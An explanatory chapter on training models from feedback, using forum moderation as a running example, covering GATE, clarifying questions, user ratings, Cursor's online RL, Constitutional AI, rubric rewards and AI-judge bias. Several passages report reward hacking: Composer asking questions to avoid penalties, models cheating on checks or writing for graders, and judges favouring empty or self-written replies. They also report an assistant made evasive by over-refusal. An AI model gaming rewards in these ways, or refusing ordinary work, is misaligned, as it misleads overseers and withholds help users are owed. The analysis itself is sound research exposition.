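In active learning and RLHF, people answer in a fixed form, such as "hide", "keep" or "reply A". A generative model also accepts sentences. A moderator can state a rule, give a reason for a decision or describe an exception, and the model can apply it to unlabelled comments. The model can also write questions, including some about comments that nobody has posted yet.

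### One label, one comparison and one sentence

Suppose a member writes, "Moderators, please look at this. Someone called me a worthless idiot." The moderators want to keep the comment, because the member quotes the insult only to report it.

One option is to label the new comment "keep". After its first label, the logistic regression in the first section had weights of 0.15 for insulting words and 0.10 for polite ones, and a bias of 0.05. The new comment has two insulting words and one polite one, so the model gives "hide" a probability of 0.61. One training step on the "keep" label lowers the weight on insulting words to 0.03. This also lowers the probability of "hide" for the earlier comment with three insults, which the moderators wanted to hide, from 0.67 to 0.54. The model has no feature for quotation, so training weakens the general rule about insults instead of adding an exception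 for quoted ones.

A comparison would not help with this comment, because moderators compare replies to people whose comments the forum has already hidden. The instruction "hide insults, but not insults quoted in order to report them" states both the rule and the exception, and it applies to every comment.

| Input | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The label "keep" | This comment stays up | Whether the quotation, the polite tone or the appeal to moderators was the reason |
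| Choosing reply A over reply B | This moderator thinks A is the better of the two | Why A is better, whether it is good enough, and whether the forum should have hidden the comment |
| The sentence | Insults go and reported insults stay | What counts as an insult, how to recognise a report, and what to do about threats |

The instruction works only if the model can already recognise insults, quotations and reports. The model also has to interpret what the instruction leaves unspecified, and it may apply the exception too widely. For example, a model that looks only for the word "report" would keep the comment "I'd like to report that Sam is an idiot". The moderators could add a few labelled borderline cases to the instruction to show where the exception ends.

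People can also explain in words why they chose one option over another. In *Talking Back*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a teacher who picks one of two explanations because its vocabulary suits the class. They see the main difficulty as getting such reasons into the system's memory and training, since free text can introduce new concepts that software must first identify.

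### How long the input lasts

A moderator can paste labelled comments into a prompt as examples, a technique called in-context learning. Like an instruction, these examples affect the model only while they remain in the context.

Many products also have a memory, which saves notes from one conversation and adds them to the context of later ones. A note such as "this moderator accepts sarcasm" lasts until somebody deletes it. Users can often read and correct these notes, which they can't do with parameters. However, a remark about one light-hearted discussion can become a general rule if the note leaves out the circumstances.

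When developers train later models on conversations, one person's words may affect the answers everyone gets. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. If a user who has opted out rates a reply with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. When a user rates a reply from Anthropic's model this way, Anthropic stores the whole conversation, along with any custom styles and conversation preferences.

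### Questions that the model writes

Generative active task elicitation (GATE), the 2023 method introduced in the first section, uses a language model as an interviewer. The model receives a description of the task and the conversation so far, with an instruction to write the most informative next question. Li and colleagues tested three kinds of question, which might look like this on the forum:

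- **An invented case to label:** "Should the software hide this comment? 'You quoted me calling you an idiot, and I stand by it.'"
- **A yes-or-no question:** "Should the software hide insults aimed at politicians?"
- **An open question:** "When does criticism of another member become a personal attack?"

GATE can invent a case that the forum's pool of comments lacks. A language model's inventions are at least readable, unlike many of the synthesised characters in Baum and Lang's 1992 experiment. An acquisition function would calculate how informative a question is, but GATE relies on the model to follow the instruction, which also specifies short questions without jargon on aspects that earlier questions haven't covered.

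### The 2023 experiment

Li and colleagues recruited 388 people for tasks in three domains: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Each person used one method for up to five minutes and then answered test questions. Each method had between 19 and 31 people in each domain. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, asked the questions during the session and then predicted the person's test answers from the transcript.

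Other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. In the articles task, two more groups labelled existing articles, chosen either at random or from each of 15 clusters in turn. GPT-4 received these labels in its prompt, so the experiment did not compare GATE with a classifier trained on labels.

The main measure was the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If it predicted "yes" with a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. Li and colleagues calculated how much this score had risen after each minute of interaction and measured the area under the resulting curve, which is larger for methods that learn quickly. Suppose two methods raise the score by 0.10 over five minutes. The area is 0.25 for a method that gains steadily and 0.45 for one that makes its whole gain in the first minute.

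| Domain | GATE against no information | GATE against other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | All three kinds of question were significantly better | Significantly better than labelling articles, especially with open questions |
| Stealing bread | All three were significantly better | No significant advantage |
| Email addresses | Only invented cases were significantly better | Some significant advantage over written prompts, which did slightly worse than no information |

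GATE did better than written prompts in seven of ten comparisons by this measure, and in six of ten by the final score alone. Only the yes-or-no questions beat written prompts in every domain, and in the stealing-bread domain the difference was not statistically significant. The gains were smaller and less certain on a second measure, based only on how well the predictions separated "yes" cases from "no" cases, regardless of confidence.

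Participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing a prompt, and often less. Those who wrote prompts overestimated how much they had covered. On a seven-point scale, their average rating of their coverage fell from 5.3 to 3.9 after they saw the test articles, and from 5.4 to 4.8 after they saw the test cases about bread.

The results may somewhat overstate how well GATE works, because participants could look back at their conversation while answering the test questions. Li and colleagues told them to trust their intuition if it conflicted with what they had said earlier, but couldn't check whether they did. GPT-4 is also long out of date. A current model would probably ask better questions, but it would also get more out of a written prompt, so the advantage of asking could have grown or shrunk since 2023.

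### Leading questions and unformed preferences

In one open question, GPT-4 asked about the role of society in creating situations where people feel compelled to steal bread. The wording invites sympathy for the thief. Wording could easily sway answers on the forum too. A moderator might answer "no" to both "Should members have to put up with insults?" and "Should we censor people for being blunt?", even though the two answers would point towards opposite policies.

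Li and colleagues checked whether the interviews had changed people's preferences. For each test question, they compared the share of "yes" answers among people GPT-4 had interviewed with the share among people who had written prompts, and found no effect. This is evidence that the interviews did not shift answers strongly in one direction, but changes in opposite directions would cancel out. Writing a prompt could also have changed people's minds.

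A question can change someone's mind without distorting their judgement. Participants said that GPT-4's questions raised issues they hadn't considered, especially about bread and email addresses. A moderator who has never thought about quoted insults may have no preference about them until somebody asks. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) treats helping people form preferences as a purpose of the interface. It describes a system with twelve techniques for drawing out preferences that might otherwise remain unformed or unexpressed, and a study of 12 people who used it. It is harder to tell whether a question helped a moderator think or supplied the answer. The forum could ask important questions in two opposite wordings and test the resulting rule on real comments.

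### Why models guess instead of asking

GATE tells the model to ask questions. Without such an instruction, language models have usually guessed what the user meant. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that RLHF is partly responsible. Annotators normally compare single replies, so they don't see the answer that a clarifying question would lead to, and may prefer an immediate answer even if it rests on a guess.

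Their alternative is to let the conversation continue before anyone judges it. Each annotator answers the clarifying question, sees the model's next reply and then decides. The score of a question is

(1/k) Σ [final reply to person i = the answer person i wanted]

where k is the number of people and the bracket is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. A direct answer gets the same kind of score without the extra turn.

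Suppose the forum has hidden two comments by one member, who asks, "Why did you hide my comment?" Five annotators imagine being this member. Three have the first comment in mind and two have the second. Explaining why the first comment was hidden satisfies three of the five, so that answer scores 60%. If the model asks which comment the member means and then gives four of the five the right explanation, the question scores 80%, so training favours asking. If all five had meant the same comment, asking and answering directly could both have scored 100%. The method breaks ties in favour of the direct answer, which discourages unnecessary questions.

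In tests with models of seven to eight billion parameters, the models' answers matched what people wanted 4–5% better after this kind of training than after training on ordinary comparisons. This training also made the models 3% more accurate at deciding when to ask. Software simulated the annotators, using answers that people had given in existing datasets.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) measured how often models ask for clarification without such training. Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised many of the ambiguous ones, often 60–80%. When asked the questions themselves, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for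 only about 5% of the ambiguous questions, and supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask less.

The title overstates the models' ability to recognise ambiguity. Many of them also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success came from a general tendency to answer "ambiguous". The experiment used older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. However, *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes clarifying questions as scarce in practice.

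### Training models to ask

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea of judging later turns to whole conversations. For each possible reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns, and the software calculates

average of [task score − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement score]

over the simulated continuations. The task score measures the final result, such as whether a program passes its tests. The length penalty, with weight λ, discourages long conversations, and an AI judge supplies the engagement score. A question earns a high reward only if the rest of the conversation goes better because of it.

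Wu and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters on programming conversations, then tested it on questions about short texts:

| Model | Asked about ambiguous questions | Answered clear questions directly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1, before training | 16% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1, after training | 53% | 72% |

The trained model asked clarifying questions far more often when it needed to, but for more than a quarter of the clear requests, it did not answer directly. On a forum where most requests are clear, its unnecessary questions could outnumber the useful ones.

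In a study of 201 people writing documents, the method increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. Merely telling the original model to ask questions increased the time by about 6%, and one person complained that it asked the same questions repeatedly. The model trained with the method also sometimes asked for information that people had already given.

Other researchers have tried to make the questions more relevant. *TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2025) optimizes whole sequences of questions and a final summary, which improved results on standard preference elicitation tasks by 9.32% over earlier methods. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a model for the information its questions gain. *CLEAT* (2026) includes a benchmark that separates requests with missing information from requests with false premises. For example, if a member asks why the forum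 hid a comment that is still visible, the model should correct them rather than ask which comment they mean.

Simulated users make this training affordable, but they are easier to interview than people. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* uses a simulated user that is given an exact goal in advance. A real moderator may not have a settled answer, or may change their answer after hearing the question. When Li and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the results were similar for questions about articles and email addresses but not about stealing bread. This suggests that simulations are least reliable for moral judgements, the kind that matter most to a forum. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) aims to train models for people who describe their needs less completely, often those with the least technical experience.

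### What thumbs, edits and complaints record

Once a product is in use, developers can collect judgements from its users as well as from hired annotators. Users supply them through ratings, regenerations (requests for another version of a reply), edits and complaints:

| What the user does | What developers can use it as | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks a thumb | A rating of one reply | What was good or bad about the reply |
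| Regenerates a reply and says which version is better | A preference comparison | Why one version was better |
| Edits, keeps or rejects the output | A correction or a reward | Whether the output was wrong or the user changed plans |
| Complains in the next message | An instruction for a better reply | Whether other users would agree |

Users rarely rate a model's answers with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of conversations between 372 Google programmers and a coding assistant. The programmers used the buttons on only 0.6% of about 36,000 turns. Software that looked for approval or frustration in their messages found one or the other in about 8%, and roughly seven-eighths of those were negative. The software's classifications matched people's in 75% of a sample, so it picks up more feedback than the buttons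 but makes many mistakes. It also detects how the programmers felt, which is an imperfect guide to whether an answer was correct, because a correct answer can still frustrate someone.

In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. They sought out people who had given feedback, so the results describe active contributors rather than users in general. Of the respondents, 76% had given a thumbs up or down, 63% had rated a regenerated reply and only 29% had written comments. More than three-quarters were under 35, 63% were men, and 41% had used AI or data science tools in more than a basic way before trying ChatGPT. People who had used such tools were also more likely to write comments. A model trained on such feedback could fit a small, technically experienced group.

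The 78 respondents who had not given feedback most often said they didn't know they could. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with eBay to review feedback tools in 32 products and found that this was still a problem. The tools were often hard to find, used unclear terms and offered users little in return.

Cooper and Zafiroglu mainly criticise the buttons for treating feedback as a series of private opinions about individual replies. Users couldn't revise their feedback or discuss it with each other through the interface, and people who don't use ChatGPT couldn't take part. Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives for respondents' written comments. On the forum, a thumb button under each reply would collect opinions only from people whose comments the software had hidden. Members whom those comments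 had insulted would have no say, although the policy exists partly to protect them.

### When ordinary use becomes the reward

Some products turn users' behaviour directly into training rewards. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, does this for a feature that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the principle with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

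0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by showing suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The reward that Cursor actually uses also depends on the size of the suggestion, among other things. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together these figures mean that the total number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

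Cursor trains Composer, its model for larger programming tasks, in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on real users, the training increased the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

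But Composer could lose reward for bad code and not for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues noticed a steep fall in edits and changed the reward. The number of questions a model asks is therefore a poor measure of success by itself. Wu and colleagues' reward would be harder to exploit in this way because it depends on the final result.

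### Learning from complaints

A written complaint often explains what was wrong, which a thumbs-down rating does not. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in about 100 chatbot conversations. Later in the conversations, more than half of the messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Users sometimes praised chatbots for going along with inappropriate requests, so training on praise could make a model less safe.

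Liu and colleagues also had a stronger model rewrite replies that users had complained about, either with or without seeing the complaint, and used the rewrites for training. Showing the stronger model the complaint helped on short questions that researchers had designed, but not on longer, more complex ones.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that complaints are more useful than such results suggest. They damaged good answers, for example by changing a command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account. They then asked two models to improve these answers, as well as replies that had drawn real complaints, with or without feedback. The table shows how often each model fixed the problem.

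| Test | Model | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged answers | Larger | 86% | 96% |
| Damaged answers | Smaller | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints | Larger | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints | Smaller | 26% | 53% |

An AI judge that compared the two versions without seeing the feedback often missed the improvement. When only the version written with feedback fixed the problem raised in a real complaint, the judge preferred that version just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. This could explain why earlier studies found little benefit.

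The evidence is stronger for the damaged answers than for the real complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used software to decide whether each problem had gone away, and its decisions agreed well with people's for the damaged answers (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly for the real complaints (0.24). Responding to a complaint also doesn't guarantee a better answer, since the user may be wrong.

Even a correct complaint may not apply to other users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to classify whether each real complaint should affect the answers given to all future users who ask the same question, and it classified only 47.9% that way. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. Developers could reasonably have the model remember that preference for that user, but if they trained on it, the model might start leaving meat and cheese out of everyone's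 recipes.

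## Written principles, rubrics and AI judges

An instruction in a prompt affects a model's answers only while it remains in the context. Developers can make its effect last by having an AI judge apply it to thousands of outputs, then training on the judge's decisions. A page of human writing can produce hundreds of thousands of training examples this way. The judge is inexpensive to run and often right, but it repeats its mistakes thousands of times and has done poorly on some questions that experts find hard.

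### Constitutional AI, step by step

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train Anthropic's assistant to be harmless without asking anyone to label harmful answers. Crowdworkers had supplied such labels for an earlier version. They had tended to reward evasive answers, so the assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. The team replaced these labels with 16 short principles for criticising answers and another 16 for comparing them, and called such a set a constitution. Training had four steps:

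1. **Critique.** A model already trained to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response. It then receives a principle, picked at random, and an instruction to identify what is wrong with its answer.
2. **Revision.** The same model rewrites the answer in the light of the critique. The team repeated these two steps four times per prompt, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.
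3. **AI comparisons.** The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. Another language model reads both, along with a principle, and gives the probability that each is the better one.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** These comparisons help train a reward model, which then trains the fine-tuned model as in RLHF.

In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then writes in its critique that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and revises its answer to advise against hacking. A forum could use the same procedure with a principle such as "choose the reply that explains the rule without humiliating the author".

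The team used about 183,000 provocative prompts, more than three-quarters of them written by a language model, and generated one AI comparison for each. People still supplied about 135,000 comparisons of helpfulness, so the constitution replaced only part of the human feedback.

The large models' critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and skipping them made almost no difference to the revisions. Bai and colleagues kept them because they might show how the model reached its revision.

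### Using the judge's confidence

A person who compares two replies usually records only a choice, but a language model can also supply a probability. Suppose the judge gives reply A a 70% chance of being better than reply B. If developers record this simply as a win for A, the reward model's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so training keeps pushing them apart. If they record the probability itself, the loss is

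−0.7 ln σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.3 ln σ(r(B) − r(A))

which is lowest when the gap is ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. Bai and colleagues got much better results with these "soft" labels.

They also tried having the judge reason in writing before it chose. This made large models more accurate, but the judge usually named the winner in its reasoning, so the probabilities that followed were almost always close to 0 or 1. The team therefore limited them to between 40% and 60%, which kept the target gap in any comparison to at most ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. Without this limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

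### Did the principles beat human labels?

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for harmlessness. It was also virtually never evasive. However, the instructions to annotators had changed. The people who labelled data for the older assistant had chosen the more harmless answer, which favoured evasion, while those who judged the final models were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an AI judge is better than people who follow the same principles.

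Written principles are easier to revise than human labels. When Bai and colleagues trained their assistant for too long, it became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valued" to most of its answers, a form of reward hacking. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, and the AI judge could then relabel everything without new annotators. With human labels, the team would have had to collect many of the comparisons again.

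The researchers chose the original principles informally and suggested that a wider group should redevelop them. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution that also explains the reasons for its principles. OpenAI has also published rules for its models, and its account of the GPT-4o episode lists compliance with them among the rewards used in training. Outsiders can read and dispute these documents, but they generally can't see how a judge applied them to particular answers.

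### From a rubric to a reward

A principle such as "be considerate" applies to every reply but leaves the judge to decide what it requires. A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller questions. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward for response y to prompt x as

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the judge decides that the response meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria for avoiding a common mistake, which they call pitfalls, had a weight of 0.9.

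Suppose the forum writes a rubric with three criteria and uses it to grade three replies to the same author. Reply A names the broken rule and quotes the offending phrase. Reply B says only that the comment "violated our guidelines". Reply C names the rule and suggests a better wording, but calls the author childish.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the rule that the comment broke | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
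| Explains how to reword the comment | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids insulting the author | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | 1.9 / 2.6 = **0.73** | 0.9 / 2.6 = **0.35** | 1.7 / 2.6 = **0.65** |

Gunjal and colleagues had the model write 16 responses to each prompt. They trained it with GRPO, a relative of PPO that makes responses more likely if they score above the average for their prompt. The forum replies average 0.58, so training would make reply C more likely despite its insult. The forum could prevent this by giving any insulting reply a reward of zero. The average would then be 0.36, and only reply A would be above it.

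Alternatively, the judge can read the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10. This avoids choosing exact weights, and it worked best overall in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, but the reason for a given score is harder to find.

An automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, is equivalent to a rubric with one criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes an experiment in which combining automatic checks with rubrics worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty reasoning even when the final answer is correct.

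### Do rubrics work better than a simple score?

In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on about 3,500 medical prompts. They tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

| Training method | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, without a rubric | 23.9% |
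| Judge's score, by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by a model were as good as those written by people, but only when the model had a reference answer to work from. Without one, the model's rubrics were barely better than having the judge compare responses with the reference directly. An expert may not need to write the rubric, as long as the model has a good answer to work from. Forum moderators might find it easier to write one excellent reply to a difficult case than to list everything that made it good.

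The scores probably overstate the benefit, because HealthBench itself grades responses by rubric. In the main tests, the same small model, GPT-4o mini, both supplied the rewards and graded the results, so the trained model could have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. In those tests, the best rubric method beat simple scoring by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but by only 7% on multiple-choice science questions, where scores depend much less on the judge.

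A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether a response is concise, did worse than a rubric written for each prompt. The forum's three criteria would have the same weakness. For example, if a member's comment had quoted an insult to report it, a good reply would apologise and restore the comment, but none of the criteria covers that.

A model can also learn to meet a criterion without achieving its purpose. If the judge checked only whether a reply names a rule, the model could name any rule and get full credit. The security startup Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, warns that models can learn to pass a check without doing the task. In its tests, GPT-6.2 Astra, a leading OpenAI model in late 2026, cheated in only 0.8% of cases, less than any other model. But the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its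 Head Gets Dumb*, complains that Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression, but it is compatible with Gray Swan's result because a model can write for the grader without breaking any rules.

### Who writes the rubrics

Writing criteria and grading answers have become a large business. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a CNN report by Gold from February 2026, describes the work of Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. Chiao tests models with situations from her practice, asking questions as a patient and a doctor, and intervenes when an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe. She works through Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers. Mercor's experts agree on a rubric with others in their field and use it to grade the model's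 responses.

Mercor said it was paying experts more than $1 million a day, mostly for work in software engineering, finance, medicine and law. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports rates of up to $250 an hour for dermatologists and $150 for poets.

Journalists do similar work, though only some of it draws on their particular skills. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* profiles four of them, and Al Jazeera's *يدربون من ينافسهم.. عندما يصبح الصحفيون وقودا لثورة الذكاء الاصطناعي* summarises their jobs in Arabic. Bettina Blass, in Germany, taught a specialised model to turn press releases and official alerts into news stories with the most important facts first. Khaleda Khan checked text and transcripts for xAI's chatbot, Grok, and found breaking news especially hard because the model might invent details. Darius Osborne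 rated videos and AI outputs for Meta. Bisma Farooq, in India, labelled images and identified languages, and found the work repetitive and uncreative.

Working conditions can also make good judgement harder. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 about people who train AI to replace them, follows Katya, a former freelance journalist. She joined several hundred people who wrote questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Nobody told Katya whose model she was training or what it was for, so she had to define a good answer without knowing who would read it. Managers paused the project two days after she started and then cancelled it.

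Experts also disagree on some subjects. Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics for a funnier model. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said the difficulty was that people find different things funny, and concluded that the company needed experts who understood humour in different places. The same problem arises on a forum whose members disagree about sarcasm. A rubric makes the judge more consistent, but someone still has to decide whose standard the judge should apply.

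### Language models as annotators in active learning

A language model can also replace the annotator in active learning, labelling the examples that a smaller model selects. FutureSearch's *Replacing human data labeling with LLMs in active learning* tested this on short texts in 14 categories, such as "film", "village" and "athlete". In each of ten rounds, a simple classifier selected the 20 texts it was least certain about, as measured by entropy. These texts then received either the dataset's existing labels or labels from a language model. FutureSearch repeated the experiment ten times.

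| Source of the 200 labels | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Existing labels | 80.6% |
| Language model | 80.7% |

The language model agreed with the existing labels 96.1% of the time. About eight of its 200 labels differed, with no measurable effect on the classifier. The 200 labels cost $0.26 and took less than five minutes. FutureSearch gives a price of $0.05–0.10 per item for simple tasks on a crowdwork site, so 200 human labels would cost $10–20.

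FutureSearch sells the labelling service it tested, and it chose an easy task, since people rarely disagree about whether a text describes a film or a village. Models did much worse on the clickbait task in Google's ads-safety study, and the forum's "hide" and "keep" labels are probably more like the clickbait labels.

Even with such cheap labels, having the language model read millions of comments a day would be slow and expensive, so it makes sense to train a small "student" model on a limited number of the large "teacher" model's labels. *LLM on a Budget* (Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, uses active learning to choose which texts the teacher labels. The method takes texts in random order and selects each with a probability that rises with the student's uncertainty. Suppose the forum scales the score so that a comment with a 0.5 probability of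 "hide" has a 100% chance of selection. A comment at 0.95 then has a 10% chance. The software doesn't have to search the whole pool for the most uncertain comment, and it sometimes selects comments the student is confident about, like the coded slurs that uncertainty sampling missed.

Across five kinds of student model, this method needed 80% fewer labels than random selection in the best case. But the student is meant to imitate the teacher, so if the teacher consistently misreads the forum's slang, a student that imitates it well will misread it too.

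### Biases in AI judges

An AI judge can be consistent and still favour the wrong responses. In the online DPO experiments, for example, one judge preferred empty responses.

Developers can correct some of an AI judge's biases by changing how they present the replies. If the judge favours whichever reply comes first, they can show it the pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose coming first adds 0.4 to a reply's score, and reply B is really better than reply A by 0.3. With A first, the judge wrongly scores A higher by 0.1. With B first, it scores B higher by 0.7. The average is a lead of 0.3 for B, which is correct because each reply gets the bonus once and it cancels out. Swapping the order doesn't correct a preference for long replies or for the judge's own style, because a reply's length and style are the same in either position.

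AI judges also tend to rate their own output too highly. This is a particular problem in training, where the judge is often the same model that writes the replies, or a closely related one, so training could reward the model for sounding like itself.

Self-preference also makes comparisons between models hard to interpret. According to Inc. Russia, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems and used GPT-6 Astra to judge the 135 resulting papers. Astra, itself a contestant, found no violations of scientific integrity in 11 of its own papers, compared with six by GPT-5.6 Sol, four by Claude Opus 5.5 and none by the other six systems. Astra may well have been the best, but favouritism could also explain the result. Scientists who checked its verdicts agreed with all of those on research direction but only about two-thirds of those on scientific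 quality. A second judge from another company would have been a simple safeguard.

### A test of expert judgement

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, where there is no quick way to find out who is right. A language model wrote the proposals. For each set of proposals, four experienced researchers independently gave scores from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

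Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because somebody had misread a proposal. Estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions and 68% among the revised preferences in which researchers had strong confidence. The team then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Each model's result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test shows a gap between models and people but can't reliably rank the models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

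Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each proposal answers it. A forum's judge could make a similar mistake by rewarding the reply that follows the moderators' instructions most literally, even if another reply would calm the author down.

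The 77% figure is also only an estimate, because Baig and colleagues often had to combine scores from different people when no other researcher had rated both proposals in a pair. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both, agreement was 83%.

An AI judge can be useful without matching people perfectly, because people also disagree with each other. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares AI judges with a panel of human reviewers and uses each reviewer's agreement with the panel as the benchmark. If the forum's moderators each agree with the majority of the others 80% of the time, a judge that agrees with the majority 78% of the time is nearly as good as one more moderator. The majority must exclude the moderator being tested, because that person's own vote would raise the benchmark.

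### When models train on their own output

Repeatedly training models on AI-written data can cause a different problem, because rare kinds of reply can disappear by chance. Suppose 2% of the forum's human-written replies admit that the moderators made a mistake. The forum trains a model on these replies, has it write 100 new ones, trains the next model only on those, and so on. Assume that each model's chance of writing an admission equals the share of admissions in its training data. There is a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that the first 100 replies include no admissions, after which no later model will write any. If the process continues for long enough, there is a 98% chance that admissions disappear and a 2% chance that every reply contains one.

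This loss of variety is called model collapse. One measure of variety is the chance that two randomly chosen replies differ, which here means that one admits a mistake and the other doesn't. With n replies per round, this chance is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round, on average. The table shows how much the outcome depends on what else is in the training data.

| Training data for each new model | Average variety, compared with the human replies |
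|---|---|
| 100 replies from the previous model | Halves every 69 rounds |
| 90 replies from the previous model and 10 new human ones | Settles at about 95% |
| The original 100 human replies and 100 from every model so far | Never falls below 99% |

Keeping the old data prevents collapse because each new batch becomes a smaller part of the total, so its random errors have less and less effect. Collapse happens when each generation's data replaces the data before it, and is not an inevitable result of using AI-made text.

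Real models also make systematic errors, which don't average out. Suppose an AI judge selects the replies for each new round, and its preference for apologies multiplies the odds of an apologetic reply by 1.5 each time. If 20% of replies are apologetic at first, 65% will be after five rounds and 94% after ten. Writing more replies per round would not help, because a larger sample reduces only random error.

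AI-made labels can preserve mistakes in the same way. If the forum's model confidently labels coded slurs "keep" and then trains on its own labels, it will only become more confident in the mistake. A filter helps if it adds information the model lacks, such as the results of running a program's tests or the judgement of a moderator who recognises the slurs. A second copy of the same model doesn't add any.

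### Fresh judgement and audits

Moderators can't check every AI label, but they can concentrate on the cases where two models disagree. Suppose two models each mislabel 10% of 10,000 comments, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 1,800 comments. If moderators label all of those correctly, about 100 errors will remain, where both models were wrong, compared with 1,000 from one model alone.

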